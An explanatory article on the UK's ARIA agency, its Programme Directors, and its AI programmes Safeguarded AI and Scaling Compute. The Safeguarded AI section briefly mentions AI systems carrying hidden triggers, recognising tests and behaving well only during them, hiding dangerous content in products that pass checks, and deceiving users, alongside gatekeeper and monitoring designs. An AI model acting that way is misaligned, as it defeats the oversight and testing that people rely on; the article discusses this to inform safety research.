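# Programme Directors at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and the AI programmes they run

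## How ARIA works and what a Programme Director does

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds scientific and technical research with a high risk of failure but large potential benefits. It began operating in January 2023. ARIA hires scientists and engineers for fixed terms as Programme Directors. Each designs a research programme with a budget of around £50 million, and chooses and manages the teams that work on it. Ministers fund ARIA but do not choose the research. The programmes cover fields as different as synthetic plants and brain implants. Several concern AI, including Safeguarded AI, which seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave, and Scaling Compute, which looks for far more efficient computing hardware.

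### Origins, law and money

*Thinking allowed*, Brightwell's 2024 profile of ARIA, traces the agency to a blog by Dominic Cummings, who later ran the Vote Leave campaign and then became Boris Johnson's chief adviser in Downing Street. Cummings argued that Britain needed its own version of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Under its original name, ARPA, that agency had funded a precursor of GPS and the ARPANET, from which the internet grew. Cummings admired its method as much as its results. It gave a few technically able managers money and wide freedom, with very little committee oversight. Several American departments, Germany and Japan have set up bodies inspired by this "ARPA model".

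Johnson took up the idea, and the March 2020 Budget set aside £800 million. Kwasi Kwarteng, then Business Secretary, announced the agency on 19 February 2021, about three months after Cummings left government. The UK government's press release, *UK to launch new research agency to support high risk, high reward*, promised a much higher tolerance for failure than is normal and the power to start and stop projects according to their success.

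A month later, the UK government's policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021) gave a fuller rationale. Researchers had complained that layers of approval and review, however well meant, stifle creativity. Government budgeting also generally requires a project's objectives and economic returns to be fixed in advance, which nobody can do honestly for research whose outcome is unknown. The government expected most programmes to miss their ambitious aims.

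In February 2021, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee argued that the planned agency lacked a purpose, and the committee's chair, Greg Clark, told ministers to make up their minds about its mission, Computer Weekly reported. Ministers left the mission open deliberately. They wrote in the policy statement that their main concern was how research is funded rather than which field or industry it serves, and that each programme would have a defined mission but the agency as a whole would not. This leaves Programme Directors with much of the responsibility for deciding what the agency does, since nobody above them has settled its purpose in any detail.

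Parliament passed the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* on 24 February 2022, and its main provisions were in force from 25 January 2023. Section 3, headed "tolerance to failure", allows but does not require ARIA to give particular weight to the large benefits that could come from research with a high risk of failing. Section 8 bars ministers from dissolving the agency by regulation for ten years, until February 2032, and even then they would need a vote of both Houses. This protection is narrower than the common phrase "ten-year mandate" suggests, because it doesn't guarantee ARIA's funding and a later Parliament could repeal the Act. The minister may make grants to the agency, with conditions attached, but does not have to.

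ARIA's income has still grown. At the June 2025 spending review, the government promised it at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). That October, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then sponsored the agency, published yearly figures. DSIT (2025) planned £184 million for 2025/26, then £220 million, £300 million, £300 million and £400 million in the years to 2029/30, a total of £1.22 billion over the last four years. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, is due £38.6 billion over the same four years, about 32 times as much. ARIA's share is about five times the sum planned for the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

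### Gur, Clifford and Fisher

In February 2022 the government named Peter Highnam, the deputy director of DARPA, as ARIA's chief executive, but it had withdrawn the announcement by the end of April, according to Computer Weekly's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency gets CEO and chairman*. On 19 July Kwarteng appointed Ilan Gur as chief executive and Matt Clifford as chair.

Gur, a materials scientist with a doctorate from Berkeley, had been one of the first Programme Directors at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's ARPA-style agency. ARIA would be built around a version of that job. He had also started two science companies and Activate, a non-profit that helps scientists bring research to market. Clifford, who came from investment, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which backs technical people who want to start companies, and had sat on the council of Innovate UK, the state's innovation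 funder. According to the UK government's announcement, *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, Gur would set the agenda and build the team, while Clifford would oversee governance.

Gur did not want to copy DARPA's idea of a good manager, so a colleague interviewed about 60 people who lead innovation today and asked what the role needed. The answers included creativity, the ability to bring others along, and a record of turning a vision into action. Gur also kept ARIA from taking shares or intellectual property from the work it funds, although the Act permits it to invest in companies and the 2021 policy statement listed equity stakes among the tools a director might use. He said in an interview for techUK's *Institutions of Innovation* (2024) that he did not want universities, companies and other funders to come to see the agency as a competitor.

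Clifford's formal power as chair was over appointments. Under the Act, the chair appoints every chief executive after the first, along with the other executive members of the board, and a minister can refuse consent only on grounds of national security. A chief executive may serve at most two terms of up to five years each. Clifford used this power to appoint a chief executive once. ARIA announced on 27 June 2025, in *A new chapter* (2025), that it was looking for Gur's successor, and put Clifford on the interview panel with Angela Maclean, Jason Chin and Cheryl Martin. ARIA received 314 applications and named Kathleen Fisher that November. She took over in February 2026, when Gur returned to America. Clifford stayed on as chair until resigning in September 2026.

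Fisher, a computer scientist, was chairing the department at Tufts University when ARIA chose her as chief executive, and had worked at DARPA twice. At DARPA she started HACMS, a programme that used formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that software meets its specification, to protect an unmanned helicopter's software. In a 2014 test flight, hackers tried to seize control of the helicopter and failed. She later ran DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which had more than 50 programmes and a $500 million portfolio. Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) predicted questions about a shift towards defence research.

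### From application to funded research

Suraj Bramhavar, an electrical engineer, joined ARIA in October 2023 from Sync Computing, a cloud-computing company he had co-founded. Gur told Brightwell that the recruitment of directors began by asking applicants how they would spend £50 million on research that could alter Britain's future. He hoped the question would attract people ready to leave a good career for three to five years. Bramhavar fits that description. In ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), he recalls having to trade long-term impact against near-term profit while running a company based on his own research, and finding more creative freedom at ARIA.

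Candidates need deep knowledge of a scientific or engineering field and some experience beyond academic research, but they do not need a finished plan. ARIA's terms for the second cohort also required directors to undergo national security vetting, spend at least three days a week at the London headquarters in the first and third weeks of each month, and pause any research or affiliation that might conflict with the programme. Directors who join at the same time receive the same pay, whatever they earned before.

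The appointment lasts three years, with a possible extension of two. Fisher argues that a deadline makes people bolder and more decisive. But a director spends part of the first year deciding what to fund, and research rarely finishes on a fixed schedule, so ARIA lets programmes pass from one director to another. David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", led Safeguarded AI for almost three years and handed it to Nora Ammann in spring 2026. She had been its science and technology lead from the start.

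Programme Directors in the first two cohorts began by defining an *opportunity space*, a broad area from which programmes could emerge. The area had to be very important to society, have received less attention than its likely impact justified, and be at a stage where new people or ideas could make a difference. Bramhavar's was Nature Computes Better, about computing that borrows principles from nature. Directors published descriptions of these spaces early, in numbered versions. Wheeler, for example, published the first version of *Collective Flourishing* as a sketch and invited readers to suggest programmes or new directions. A similar document, ARIA's *Manufacturing Abundance*, ended with a comment form and a promise to read every comment before choosing a first challenge.

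The director then begins what ARIA calls discovery, visiting universities, start-ups, companies and public bodies around the country to find out what is technically possible, what is missing and who might do the work. The result is a *programme thesis*, a public document that makes the case for one focused programme inside the space. ARIA shares the thesis before the design is final. In autumn 2026, for example, it was sharing a thesis called *Forecasting Evolution* under the heading *Programme development*.

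To become a programme, the thesis has to promise a scientific or technical capability that would change people's view of what is possible or valuable, could bring very large social and economic returns, and is unlikely to come about without ARIA. The last condition is awkward to prove, because a director who reports keen interest from industry weakens the claim that nobody else would pay for the work.

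The Act gives ARIA's powers to its members, who include the chief executive, the chair and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and lets them delegate any function to staff or a committee on terms they set. A Programme Director therefore spends on delegated authority, and a refusal can come from inside the agency. The minister may direct ARIA's work only on national security grounds.

ARIA's leadership decides how many approvals a director needs. The 2021 policy statement gave an illustrative example in which an industrial engineer with a plan for a flying personal vehicle gets £50,000 to write a proposal over three months, then a job and £20 million over five years. In the example, an office director and the chief executive must both approve each decision. In practice, ARIA hired people first and then helped them shape their proposals, and it more than doubled the £20 million.

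Once a programme is approved, the director opens calls for proposals. Universities, companies, non-profits and individuals can all apply, and the Act does not confine the work to Britain. Calls differ in form. In autumn 2026, ARIA's page of live calls, *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible*, listed a £20 million Safeguarded AI call on cybersecurity with rolling applications and a call on human physiology with a fixed November deadline. Under the usual terms set out in ARIA's *How we work*, applicants need no matching money from elsewhere, and ARIA caps the equity that a funded organisation may hold in companies spun out of the work, which leaves more for the founders.

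Directors can also award *opportunity seeds*, grants of up to £500,000 for ideas that belong in the space but fall outside the main programme. A seed is at most about a hundredth the size of a typical programme and comes with less structure. It lets a director take a chance on research that the thesis doesn't cover.

Once the funding is awarded, the director manages the programme with two staff: a Technical Specialist, who is its technical lead, and a Programme Specialist. They track the progress of each Creator (ARIA's word for a person or team it funds) against the programme's goals. According to ARIA's latest advertisement for the post, the director can respond to new evidence by changing the strategy, redirecting funding, expanding promising work or stopping work that is not delivering. Whole programmes can also change direction. When Ammann took over Safeguarded AI, it was moving towards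 cybersecurity because frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme's designers had expected.

### Compared with UKRI and DARPA

Scientists applying for a standard grant from one of UKRI's research councils propose their own projects. Outside experts review each proposal, a panel ranks it against others, and the scientists who win funding run their projects with little interference. At ARIA, a Programme Director sets the aim, looks for projects that serve it, and can end them early. The 2021 policy statement left it to the agency's leaders to decide whether to use peer review.

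UKRI and ARIA both run directed research schemes, but at ARIA one technical expert on a fixed term gives the direction, instead of ministers or a panel. UKRI's Strategic Priorities Fund, for example, spread £830 million over 34 themes in support of government priorities. Panels tend towards caution because a proposal must satisfy several people. A single director can back an idea that most reviewers would reject, but can also be wrong with nobody placed to notice early. Officials considered putting ARIA inside UKRI but decided against it because UKRI's governance would not have allowed the light approval process they wanted.

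ARIA has more in common with DARPA, but DARPA's programmes all broadly serve the aims of the US Department of Defense, which can use the results. ARIA has no such department behind it, so it pays outside organisations, its Activation Partners, to bring in entrepreneurs and capital. DARPA is also larger. The single office that Fisher ran there had more than 20 managers for its 50-odd programmes, whereas all of ARIA had launched 15 programmes by August 2026. Gur was wary of the comparison. He told Brightwell that when people want ARIA to aspire to something like DARPA, "it's not Darpa they ..."

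### The cohorts

The first eight directors joined in October 2023. Their programmes, at around £50 million each, could account for about £400 million, half of ARIA's original funding. Coe, writing for the higher-education site Wonkhe, found it reassuring and perhaps surprising, given ARIA's start-up manner, that they were all well-credentialed scientists, several with business experience. The directors defined seven opportunity spaces, one of them shared by Bale and Bohndiek, and ARIA published these for comment under the title *What we're working on*.

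| Programme Director | Field | Opportunity space |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Bale | Biomedical physics | Scoping Our Planet |
| Sarah Bohndiek | Biomedical physics | Scoping Our Planet |
| Suraj Bramhavar | Electrical engineering | Nature Computes Better |
| Angie Burnett | Plant biology | Programmable Plants |
| Jacques Carolan | Applied physics and neuroscience | Scalable Neural Interfaces |
| David "davidad" Dalrymple | Software and mathematics | Mathematics for Safe AI |
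| Jenny Read | Visual neuroscience | Smarter Robot Bodies |
| Mark Symes | Electrochemistry | Future Proofing Our Climate and Weather |

Several Programme Directors had moved outside their own fields. Read, who studies vision, moved to robot hardware, and two specialists in medical physics moved to measuring the planet. This adaptability was one of the qualities Gur was looking for.

A second cohort started in April 2025. ARIA's *Our team* introduces seven of its members:

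- Rico Chandra, radiation detection
- Claire Donoghue, machine learning in healthcare and industry
- Ivan Jayapurna, materials science
- Alex Obadia, cryptography and blockchain software
- Brian Wang, synthetic biology and pandemic medicine
- Nicole Wheeler, genomics and AI for tracking infectious disease
- Yannick Wurm, evolutionary genomics

ARIA put the total across both cohorts at sixteen. Ryan Olf, who runs the call on human physiology, and Ammann are also Programme Directors.

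The third cohort will start with opportunity spaces already defined. By 2026 the directors had defined fourteen, and in August Fisher replaced them with seven broader ones, including Nature-Inspired Computation and Trust Everything, Everywhere. She explained in ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* that directors in separate spaces kept arriving at the same enabling technologies, and that new directors could now look for researchers from their first day instead of spending months on definitions. Existing programmes carried on unchanged. The change also moves one of the largest decisions from the individual director to the agency, although ARIA's founding promise was to invest in the judgement of individuals. In the job advertisement, ARIA leaves a little flexibility by inviting people who are unsure which space fits them to apply anyway.

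It also calls for the judgement to see where AI could remove bottlenecks in a technical field, and to design programmes that test whether it does. The second cohort's job description did not include this. Exceptional candidates may work at 80 per cent of full time, and people can apply to share the post as co-directors. Applications closed on 28 September 2026, with online interviews to follow in October and November. The timetable in Fisher's invitation to apply, *Become an ARIA programme director*, puts the finalists' in-person day on 10 December and the start of work in May 2027, so ARIA had yet to choose the cohort in early December.

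## Safeguarded AI: mathematical guarantees for AI systems

Safeguarded AI grew out of a proposal by David "davidad" Dalrymple. Under it, a powerful AI system could act in a safety-critical setting only after a computer had checked a mathematical proof that the risk stayed within agreed limits. Nora Ammann now leads the £59 million programme. She has kept the mathematics but changed its main use to building tools that help AI agents write software and prove it secure.

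### Why davidad wanted more than tests

Companies check a new AI model mainly by testing it, which includes paying people to try to make it misbehave. Testing finds faults that developers can fix, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) objects that a clean result shows only that the testers found nothing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got round its safeguards within a day. Someone could also give a model a hidden trigger that testers would have almost no chance of finding. A capable system might even recognise a test and behave well only during the test.

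Test results apply only to similar conditions. A self-driving car that drives a million miles without failing probably fails less than once in a million miles on the same roads. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that rate may no longer hold. Advanced AI would change its surroundings far more than a car does.

The paper's 17 authors, who include Ammann and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, point to the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), davidad likewise called for the assurance people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The comparison with bridges makes the proposal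 look a little easier than it is, because steel under load behaves predictably and nobody has a comparable theory of the people and markets that an AI system might deal with.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of designs with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, for example by capping the yearly chance of a blackout. A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world behaves as the model describes. How much risk to accept is a social choice, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave to collective deliberation.

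World models vary in how much trust they deserve. A simulator that a machine has learned from data and nobody can inspect deserves little. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited deserve more, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics deserve more still. Engineers can write an adequate model for an aircraft controller by hand, but a model of the economy would need machine learning. Where people are involved, the model can list what they might do without giving probabilities, and the verifier then has to check every case.

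In davidad's original design, these parts formed a *gatekeeper*. To balance an electricity grid, for example, experts helped by AI write the model and the specification. A powerful AI that nobody needs to trust then works in isolation to produce a controller and a proof that the controller meets the specification. Operators install the controller only if the proof passes the verifier's check. They install it with a monitor, which compares the real grid with the model and switches to a simple backup when they diverge.

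The proof concerns what the powerful AI has produced, so nobody has to understand how the AI works inside. In a mid-2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, davidad compared such an AI to uranium, which is unsafe by itself but useful inside a containment vessel.

### What a one per cent guarantee means

For example, a machine might become unsafe if its temperature ever rises two degrees above its starting point. In a model of this machine, the temperature rises by one degree each minute with probability 1/11 and falls by one degree with probability 10/11. A short proof can show what would happen over unlimited time, which a simulation of any length cannot.

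Each temperature has a number V, which is 1 at the unsafe limit and ten times smaller for every degree below it. V is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and starts at 0.01. It also never rises on average, because after one minute V becomes either 10V, with probability 1/11, or V/10, with probability 10/11, and 10V/11 + V/11 = V.

Now stop the clock when the machine reaches the limit, or after some fixed number of minutes if it hasn't. The average of V at that moment is still no more than 0.01. Runs that reached the limit count for at least 1 in this average, and all other runs for at least 0, so:

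chance of reaching the limit ≤ average of V at stopping ≤ 0.01

The result is the same however many minutes one allows, so the chance of *ever* reaching the limit is at most 1 per cent.

Mathematicians call a quantity like V a supermartingale. Here it serves as a *certificate*, which is hard to find but much easier to check. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the programme, proposes training neural networks to find certificates for systems too complicated for anyone to write one by hand. A small trusted program would check each certificate, so it would not matter how the AI had found it.

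The guarantee depends on the chance of a rise being 1/11. If the real chance is 2/11, the risk of reaching the limit is (2/9)², or about 4.9 per cent. The proof would still be valid, but its model would not match the real machine.

### Whether guarantees can hold in the real world

Andrew Dickson made this objection at length in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that any proof will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. For example, engineers formally verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, but they proved nothing about the physical landing or about what would happen if a transistor failed.

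Before she became director, Ammann quoted Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and replied that a model can be true without being exact. If engineers know only that the chance of a rise is between 1/11 and 2/11, they can still prove that the chance of overheating is at most about 5 per cent across that range, though this is a weaker guarantee than an exact model would give. If they know only that a rise is no likelier than a fall, then in the worst case the machine is certain to overheat eventually, and the proof is worthless.

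The main disagreement is over whether anyone can build models of power grids or hospitals that are broad enough to be accurate but still specific enough to prove something useful. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that this is feasible "risible". The same commenter liked Ammann's idea of monitoring systems while they run, but thought it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too harsh, since the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring can help check that. Monitoring still can't help when the damage happens faster than the backup can respond.

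Dalrymple and colleagues had expected the objection and gave several replies. One is to include the model's unreliability when calculating the probability that a guarantee holds. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in ten thousand, that is about 90 per cent after a thousand steps. Because this figure falls with each step, there is good reason to approve a system for a short period and then verify it again, as Ammann suggests.

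They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out complicated, dangerous plans. This is less convincing, because the AI's model could be encoded in a neural network that nobody can read, whereas the verifier needs one that experts can audit. A guarantee also has to cover every case, not just the one working plan that an attacker needs. Their better reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. That is a good argument for explicit models, but it does not show that any particular bound is achievable.

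Dickson also accused advocates of promising a failure rate of zero, but Ammann is right that the paper is more modest. It allows for upper bounds on the failure rate, such as 1 per cent, and even for estimates that become reliable only as computation increases. It is a stretch to call the weakest of these "guaranteed".

It is also hard to prove much about even a small neural network, let alone a large one. Safeguarded AI mostly avoids proving things about large networks. The large network stays in its container and produces ordinary software or small, single-purpose networks, and the proofs are about those. The method therefore offers little for a general chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues treat the chatbot as a hard case, because a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world and a precise definition of harm.

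A clever AI might also hide something dangerous inside a product that passes every check. To prevent this, davidad would specify problems so tightly that only one answer could be correct, using perhaps fifty ranked tie-breakers. He told The Cognitive Revolution that tasks suited to this approach might account for 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. That would be a large market, but it would exclude most of what people want from AI.

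### The programme as first built

ARIA published the original Safeguarded AI thesis in early 2024. According to Ammann's summary, ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. ARIA set aside £59 million over four years and divided the work into three technical areas.

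| Original area | Purpose | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Expanded; now TA1, Tooling |
| TA2, Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit to develop AI that could use these tools | Cancelled |
| TA3, Applications | Trials in areas such as energy, telecoms and clinical trials | Redirected to cybersecurity first; now TA2, Applications |

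Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, joined as scientific director in August 2024. His research agenda, Cautious Scientist AI, also sought strong guarantees that an AI system would not take harmful actions. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) describes a role advising the whole programme, with a focus on TA2 and TA3. ARIA later cancelled one of those areas and redirected the other. The 2026 team list on ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, does not include Bengio, which suggests, but does not confirm, that his role has ended.

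ARIA's list of *Safeguarded AI* Creators names 22 theory projects, mostly at universities. ARIA asked them to write one dissertation-length document together, defining the languages in which people and AI systems would write models, specifications and certificates. In mid-2026 davidad said the document ran to hundreds of pages and was due out that September. An older version of ARIA's list had already marked seven of the projects as closed.

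Mirco Giacobbe's team at the University of Birmingham works on supermartingale certificates like the V above and aims to extend them to requirements about the order of events, such as that every alarm eventually gets a response. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead separate projects, published a joint paper in April 2026 on building a stability proof for a whole system from proofs about its parts. This matters a great deal to the programme because nobody could verify something like a national grid in one piece.

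A start-up called HASH studied how Safeguarded AI could be used in supply chains for medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified the most promising applications. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test these applications. So far, this work is preparation for a guaranteed system in daily use.

### The pivot

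By autumn 2025 ARIA was close to choosing the non-profit that would receive the £18 million for TA2. It had offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared full proposals. But each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than davidad expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, were consistent with this. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop most of the skills that TA2 was meant to fund.

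In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), davidad recalls telling Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" That option had not occurred to davidad, but he quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, then chief executive. The £18 million went to TA1. The decision clearly used a director's freedom to stop work, but applicants had already put months into their bids.

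ARIA then cancelled the second phase of TA3, which would have funded more trials in physical systems. Projects from the first phase could run to their planned end, and ARIA considered extending a few. TA3 was supposed to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI than an open chat service. ARIA concluded that this plan had depended on companies holding back their riskiest models, which was no longer realistic to expect.

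TA2 became unnecessary because AI was getting good at the work faster than planned, which helps the method. But the same progress had left too little time for TA3's gatekeeper to become the normal way to use AI.

### How davidad's view of the risk changed

By spring 2026, when he handed over to Ammann and became technical adviser, davidad was much less worried about AI than when he designed the programme.

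In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a January 2026 dialogue with Vals, davidad recalls writing some 14 years earlier that AI risk did not worry him, because he expected advanced minds to be drawn towards good values. DeepMind's Go-playing systems changed his mind. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the decisive one was AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and beat the version that had studied them. This showed him that an AI could become a brilliant strategist without absorbing anything from people.

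In 2022 he sketched the "open agency architecture", the forerunner of Safeguarded AI, and expected it to take five to ten years. An introduction to the interview, written by an AI model, puts his 2022 estimate of the chance of catastrophe at between 70 and 80 per cent. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if nobody made further progress on alignment. He still called that level of risk unacceptable. By mid-2026 his estimate of the chance of "doom" was below 5 per cent.

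The main reason is his impression of recent language models. In *Is there a natural abstraction of good*, another dialogue from that January, davidad argued that the best models have learned from human writing what it means to be good, and that this makes alignment much easier than he had thought. Gabriel Alfour disagreed, arguing that neither humans nor language models have found any such general idea of goodness and that the models regularly lie. He also warned that long conversations with them change how a person thinks. In the same dialogue, davidad conceded that models often try to deceive their users. He has said elsewhere that he cannot pass his evidence on to others, which makes his new estimate hard for them to check. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

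While davidad grew more hopeful about the models, he gave up on the political half of his plan. He had assumed that every country and company with enough computing power would agree to use AI through gatekeepers or an equivalent. He now thinks China's drive to make its own advanced chip-making machines has ended any chance of a joint slowdown, although the US and China could still agree to keep the most dangerous models from the public. He believes rogue AI is coming, and that the best use of proofs is to let trustworthy AI systems check one another's work and defend together against rogue systems.

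Ammann is more cautious about trusting the models. In her thesis she leaves open how well alignment methods will keep working as AI improves, and whether leading models will remain steerable through 2030.

### Tools and cybersecurity

Ammann set out the new direction in her thesis of May 2026. She judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and shifted her focus to making society more resilient. AI agents can now write software far faster than people can check it, and attackers can use these agents too. She proposes having the agents prove their code correct as they write it.

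The precedent is HACMS, Fisher's programme at DARPA. Its verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, held up under sustained attack by expert testers on real systems. But the work of writing proofs has historically grown out of proportion to the size of the software, and Ammann is betting that AI will change this. In November 2025, davidad's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that water systems, power grids and air traffic control now rely on.

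Starting with software also avoids much of Dickson's objection. A program follows exact rules, so a model of it can be very accurate, although faulty hardware or a wrong assumption about the attacker can still break the proof's guarantee. Even a commenter who considered most of Ammann's wider plan premature thought the part about securing software was worth saving.

The tools have to work for AI agents, whereas today's proof software was designed for people. Ammann wants a shared store in which thousands of agents can work in parallel and which accepts a new claim only with a valid proof. An early version, a proof database called Kolm, is on GitHub, and davidad expects useful tools by the end of 2027. People will still have to read the specifications, since a valid proof offers no protection if the specification is wrong. Part of TA1 therefore helps them write and audit specifications, and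 another part deals with deciding whose preferences the specifications should reflect.

ARIA's first cybersecurity call had a deadline of 1 July 2026. One track was for "blue teams", which build and verify critical software, and the other was for a "red team" to attack it. ARIA has not yet named the winners but promises on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page to do so "in the coming months". It has also opened a rolling call for more blue teams and reviews applications every quarter.

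Teams funded under the rolling call will work in eight-week sprints. They must produce software fit for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and state clearly which attacks the proofs cover and what they assume. A central red-teaming partner will then try to break each system. This is a sensible test of the approach, because an attacker can violate a proof's assumptions. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way and may make no awards in some rounds.

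ARIA first listed the programme under its Mathematics for Safe AI opportunity space and now lists it under Trust Everything, Everywhere. Ammann hopes to extend the tools later to hardware, physical infrastructure and scientific models, and may launch another applications call in 2027. The programme is due to finish at the end of that year.

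## Scaling Compute and ARIA's other AI programmes

Suraj Bramhavar's programme, Scaling Compute, funds computing hardware unlike today's chips, in the hope of making AI about a thousand times cheaper. Its budget is nearly £100 million, compared with £59 million for Safeguarded AI. One of its teams has made a working chip of a new kind, but nobody has yet shown that the chip comes close to a thousandfold saving.

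### The case for computing differently

For more than 60 years, computing power became steadily cheaper. Bramhavar argues that this has ended just as AI has sharply increased demand, so supply can catch up only if somebody finds a different way to compute. He looked for one in nature. In *Nature Computes Better*, which describes his opportunity space, Bramhavar (2023) wrote that a digital chip needs about a thousand times the physical minimum energy to flip one bit, and 10,000 times more again to send that bit across the chip.

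He also estimated that one person's ChatGPT session draws about 150 times the power of a human brain. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so a session would draw about 3 kilowatts. That is enough to run a server that normally handles many users at once, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap.

The programme thesis, *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* (Bramhavar, 2023), lists three ways in which natural systems differ from computers: they usually store and process information in the same place, they work with noise instead of suppressing it, and they don't synchronise their operations to a clock. AI suits hardware that works in these ways because it repeats a few mathematical operations many times and tolerates small errors in them.

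The main operation is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results. Wires and resistors can do this directly. The current through a resistor equals the voltage across it times its conductance (how easily it lets current through), and currents that meet in a wire add together. To work out 2×4 + 3×5, an engineer can apply 2 and 3 volts to resistors with conductances of 4 and 5 and join the wires. The combined current is 8 + 15 = 23. A grid of resistors does this for a whole matrix at once, and because the resistors hold the matrix's numbers, the circuit does not have to fetch them from a separate memory.

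Computing with currents is less exact than digital arithmetic, so engineers long assumed that such circuits would not work for large AI models. Bramhavar was encouraged by digital chip designers' finding that AI often works well with very low-precision numbers.

### What the target is measured against

ARIA's *Scaling compute* (2024), the programme's first call for proposals, set the aim of cutting the hardware cost of training large AI models by a factor of more than 1,000, without relying mainly on the most advanced chip factories. ARIA took its baseline from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that records how long different machines take to train the same model. In the worked example, 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips trained the benchmark's GPT model in 58.3 minutes. ARIA put the combined capital and operating costs at £4.4 million, or about £8,600 a chip, so a thousandfold cut would bring the total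 down to £4,400. The target also covers training time, since a very cheap machine would be little use if it took a thousand times as long.

Bramhavar chose training because it determines what AI can do, and most research on AI hardware already concerned inference, the running of finished models. Within a year this division looked too simple, because OpenAI had released models that improve their answers by reasoning at length, which means running the model many times. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had also found more efficient ways to train models much larger than the one in ARIA's baseline.

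In *Moving Targets in AI*, Bramhavar (2025) admitted that ARIA had failed to foresee how important repeated inference would become. He asked the funded teams whether to replace the cost target with a technical measure, such as operations per watt. They overwhelmingly preferred to keep the cost target, because technical specifications miss too much and cost is the biggest factor in whether people adopt a technology.

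ARIA therefore kept the thousandfold goal but decided to track the commercial hardware it has to beat. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2025), a new call for a benchmarking team, offered up to £2 million. The team would choose up-to-date AI models, estimate what pre-training, fine-tuning and inference cost on commercial machines, and report every quarter until September 2027. ARIA's *Scaling compute* (2024), an earlier call for similar work, had offered up to £1 million and asked for reports every six months.

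This makes the target a better measure of a team's own contribution, because with a fixed baseline a team could take credit for savings that Nvidia would have delivered anyway. It also makes the target potentially much harder. If commercial hardware becomes ten times cheaper by 2027 and ARIA keeps the same multiple, a team will have to cut the 2024 price by a factor of 10,000.

ARIA has been inconsistent about what the target refers to. In its September 2026 article *Scaling Compute*, the agency says it set out in 2024 to cut the cost of *running* large-scale AI, but the 2024 call was about training. The difference matters because a chip that is good at one may be useless for the other.

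### Twelve projects, and one chip

ARIA announced 12 projects in October 2024, backed by nearly £50 million. According to ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024), the agency favoured new uses of CMOS, the standard chipmaking technology, because factories can already mass-produce it. The agency turned down many good proposals on optical computing and new memory materials.

Two of the projects are building simulators. Designers can predict how an ordinary digital chip will perform before paying to make one, but the software for less conventional hardware is much less mature. A team from Imperial College London, Edinburgh and Cambridge represents an AI model as a graph of calculations and the data passing between them, then maps the graph onto a proposed machine to estimate the machine's performance. Imec, a Belgian research centre, is adding what it knows about manufacturing costs. With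 such tools, a designer could learn early on, for example, that a very fast multiplier would be idle most of the time because data reaches it too slowly.

Two other projects work on the connections between chips. A large model runs across many chips, which must keep exchanging results. Alphawave Semi is designing circuits that link electronics to optical connections, and wants to carry more than 10 terabits a second through each millimetre of a chip's edge. It hopes to join tens of thousands of chips up to 150 metres apart. A team at Oxford is rethinking the network as a whole. ARIA's team page, *Scaling Compute*, lists aims for the simulation and networking projects but no measurements.

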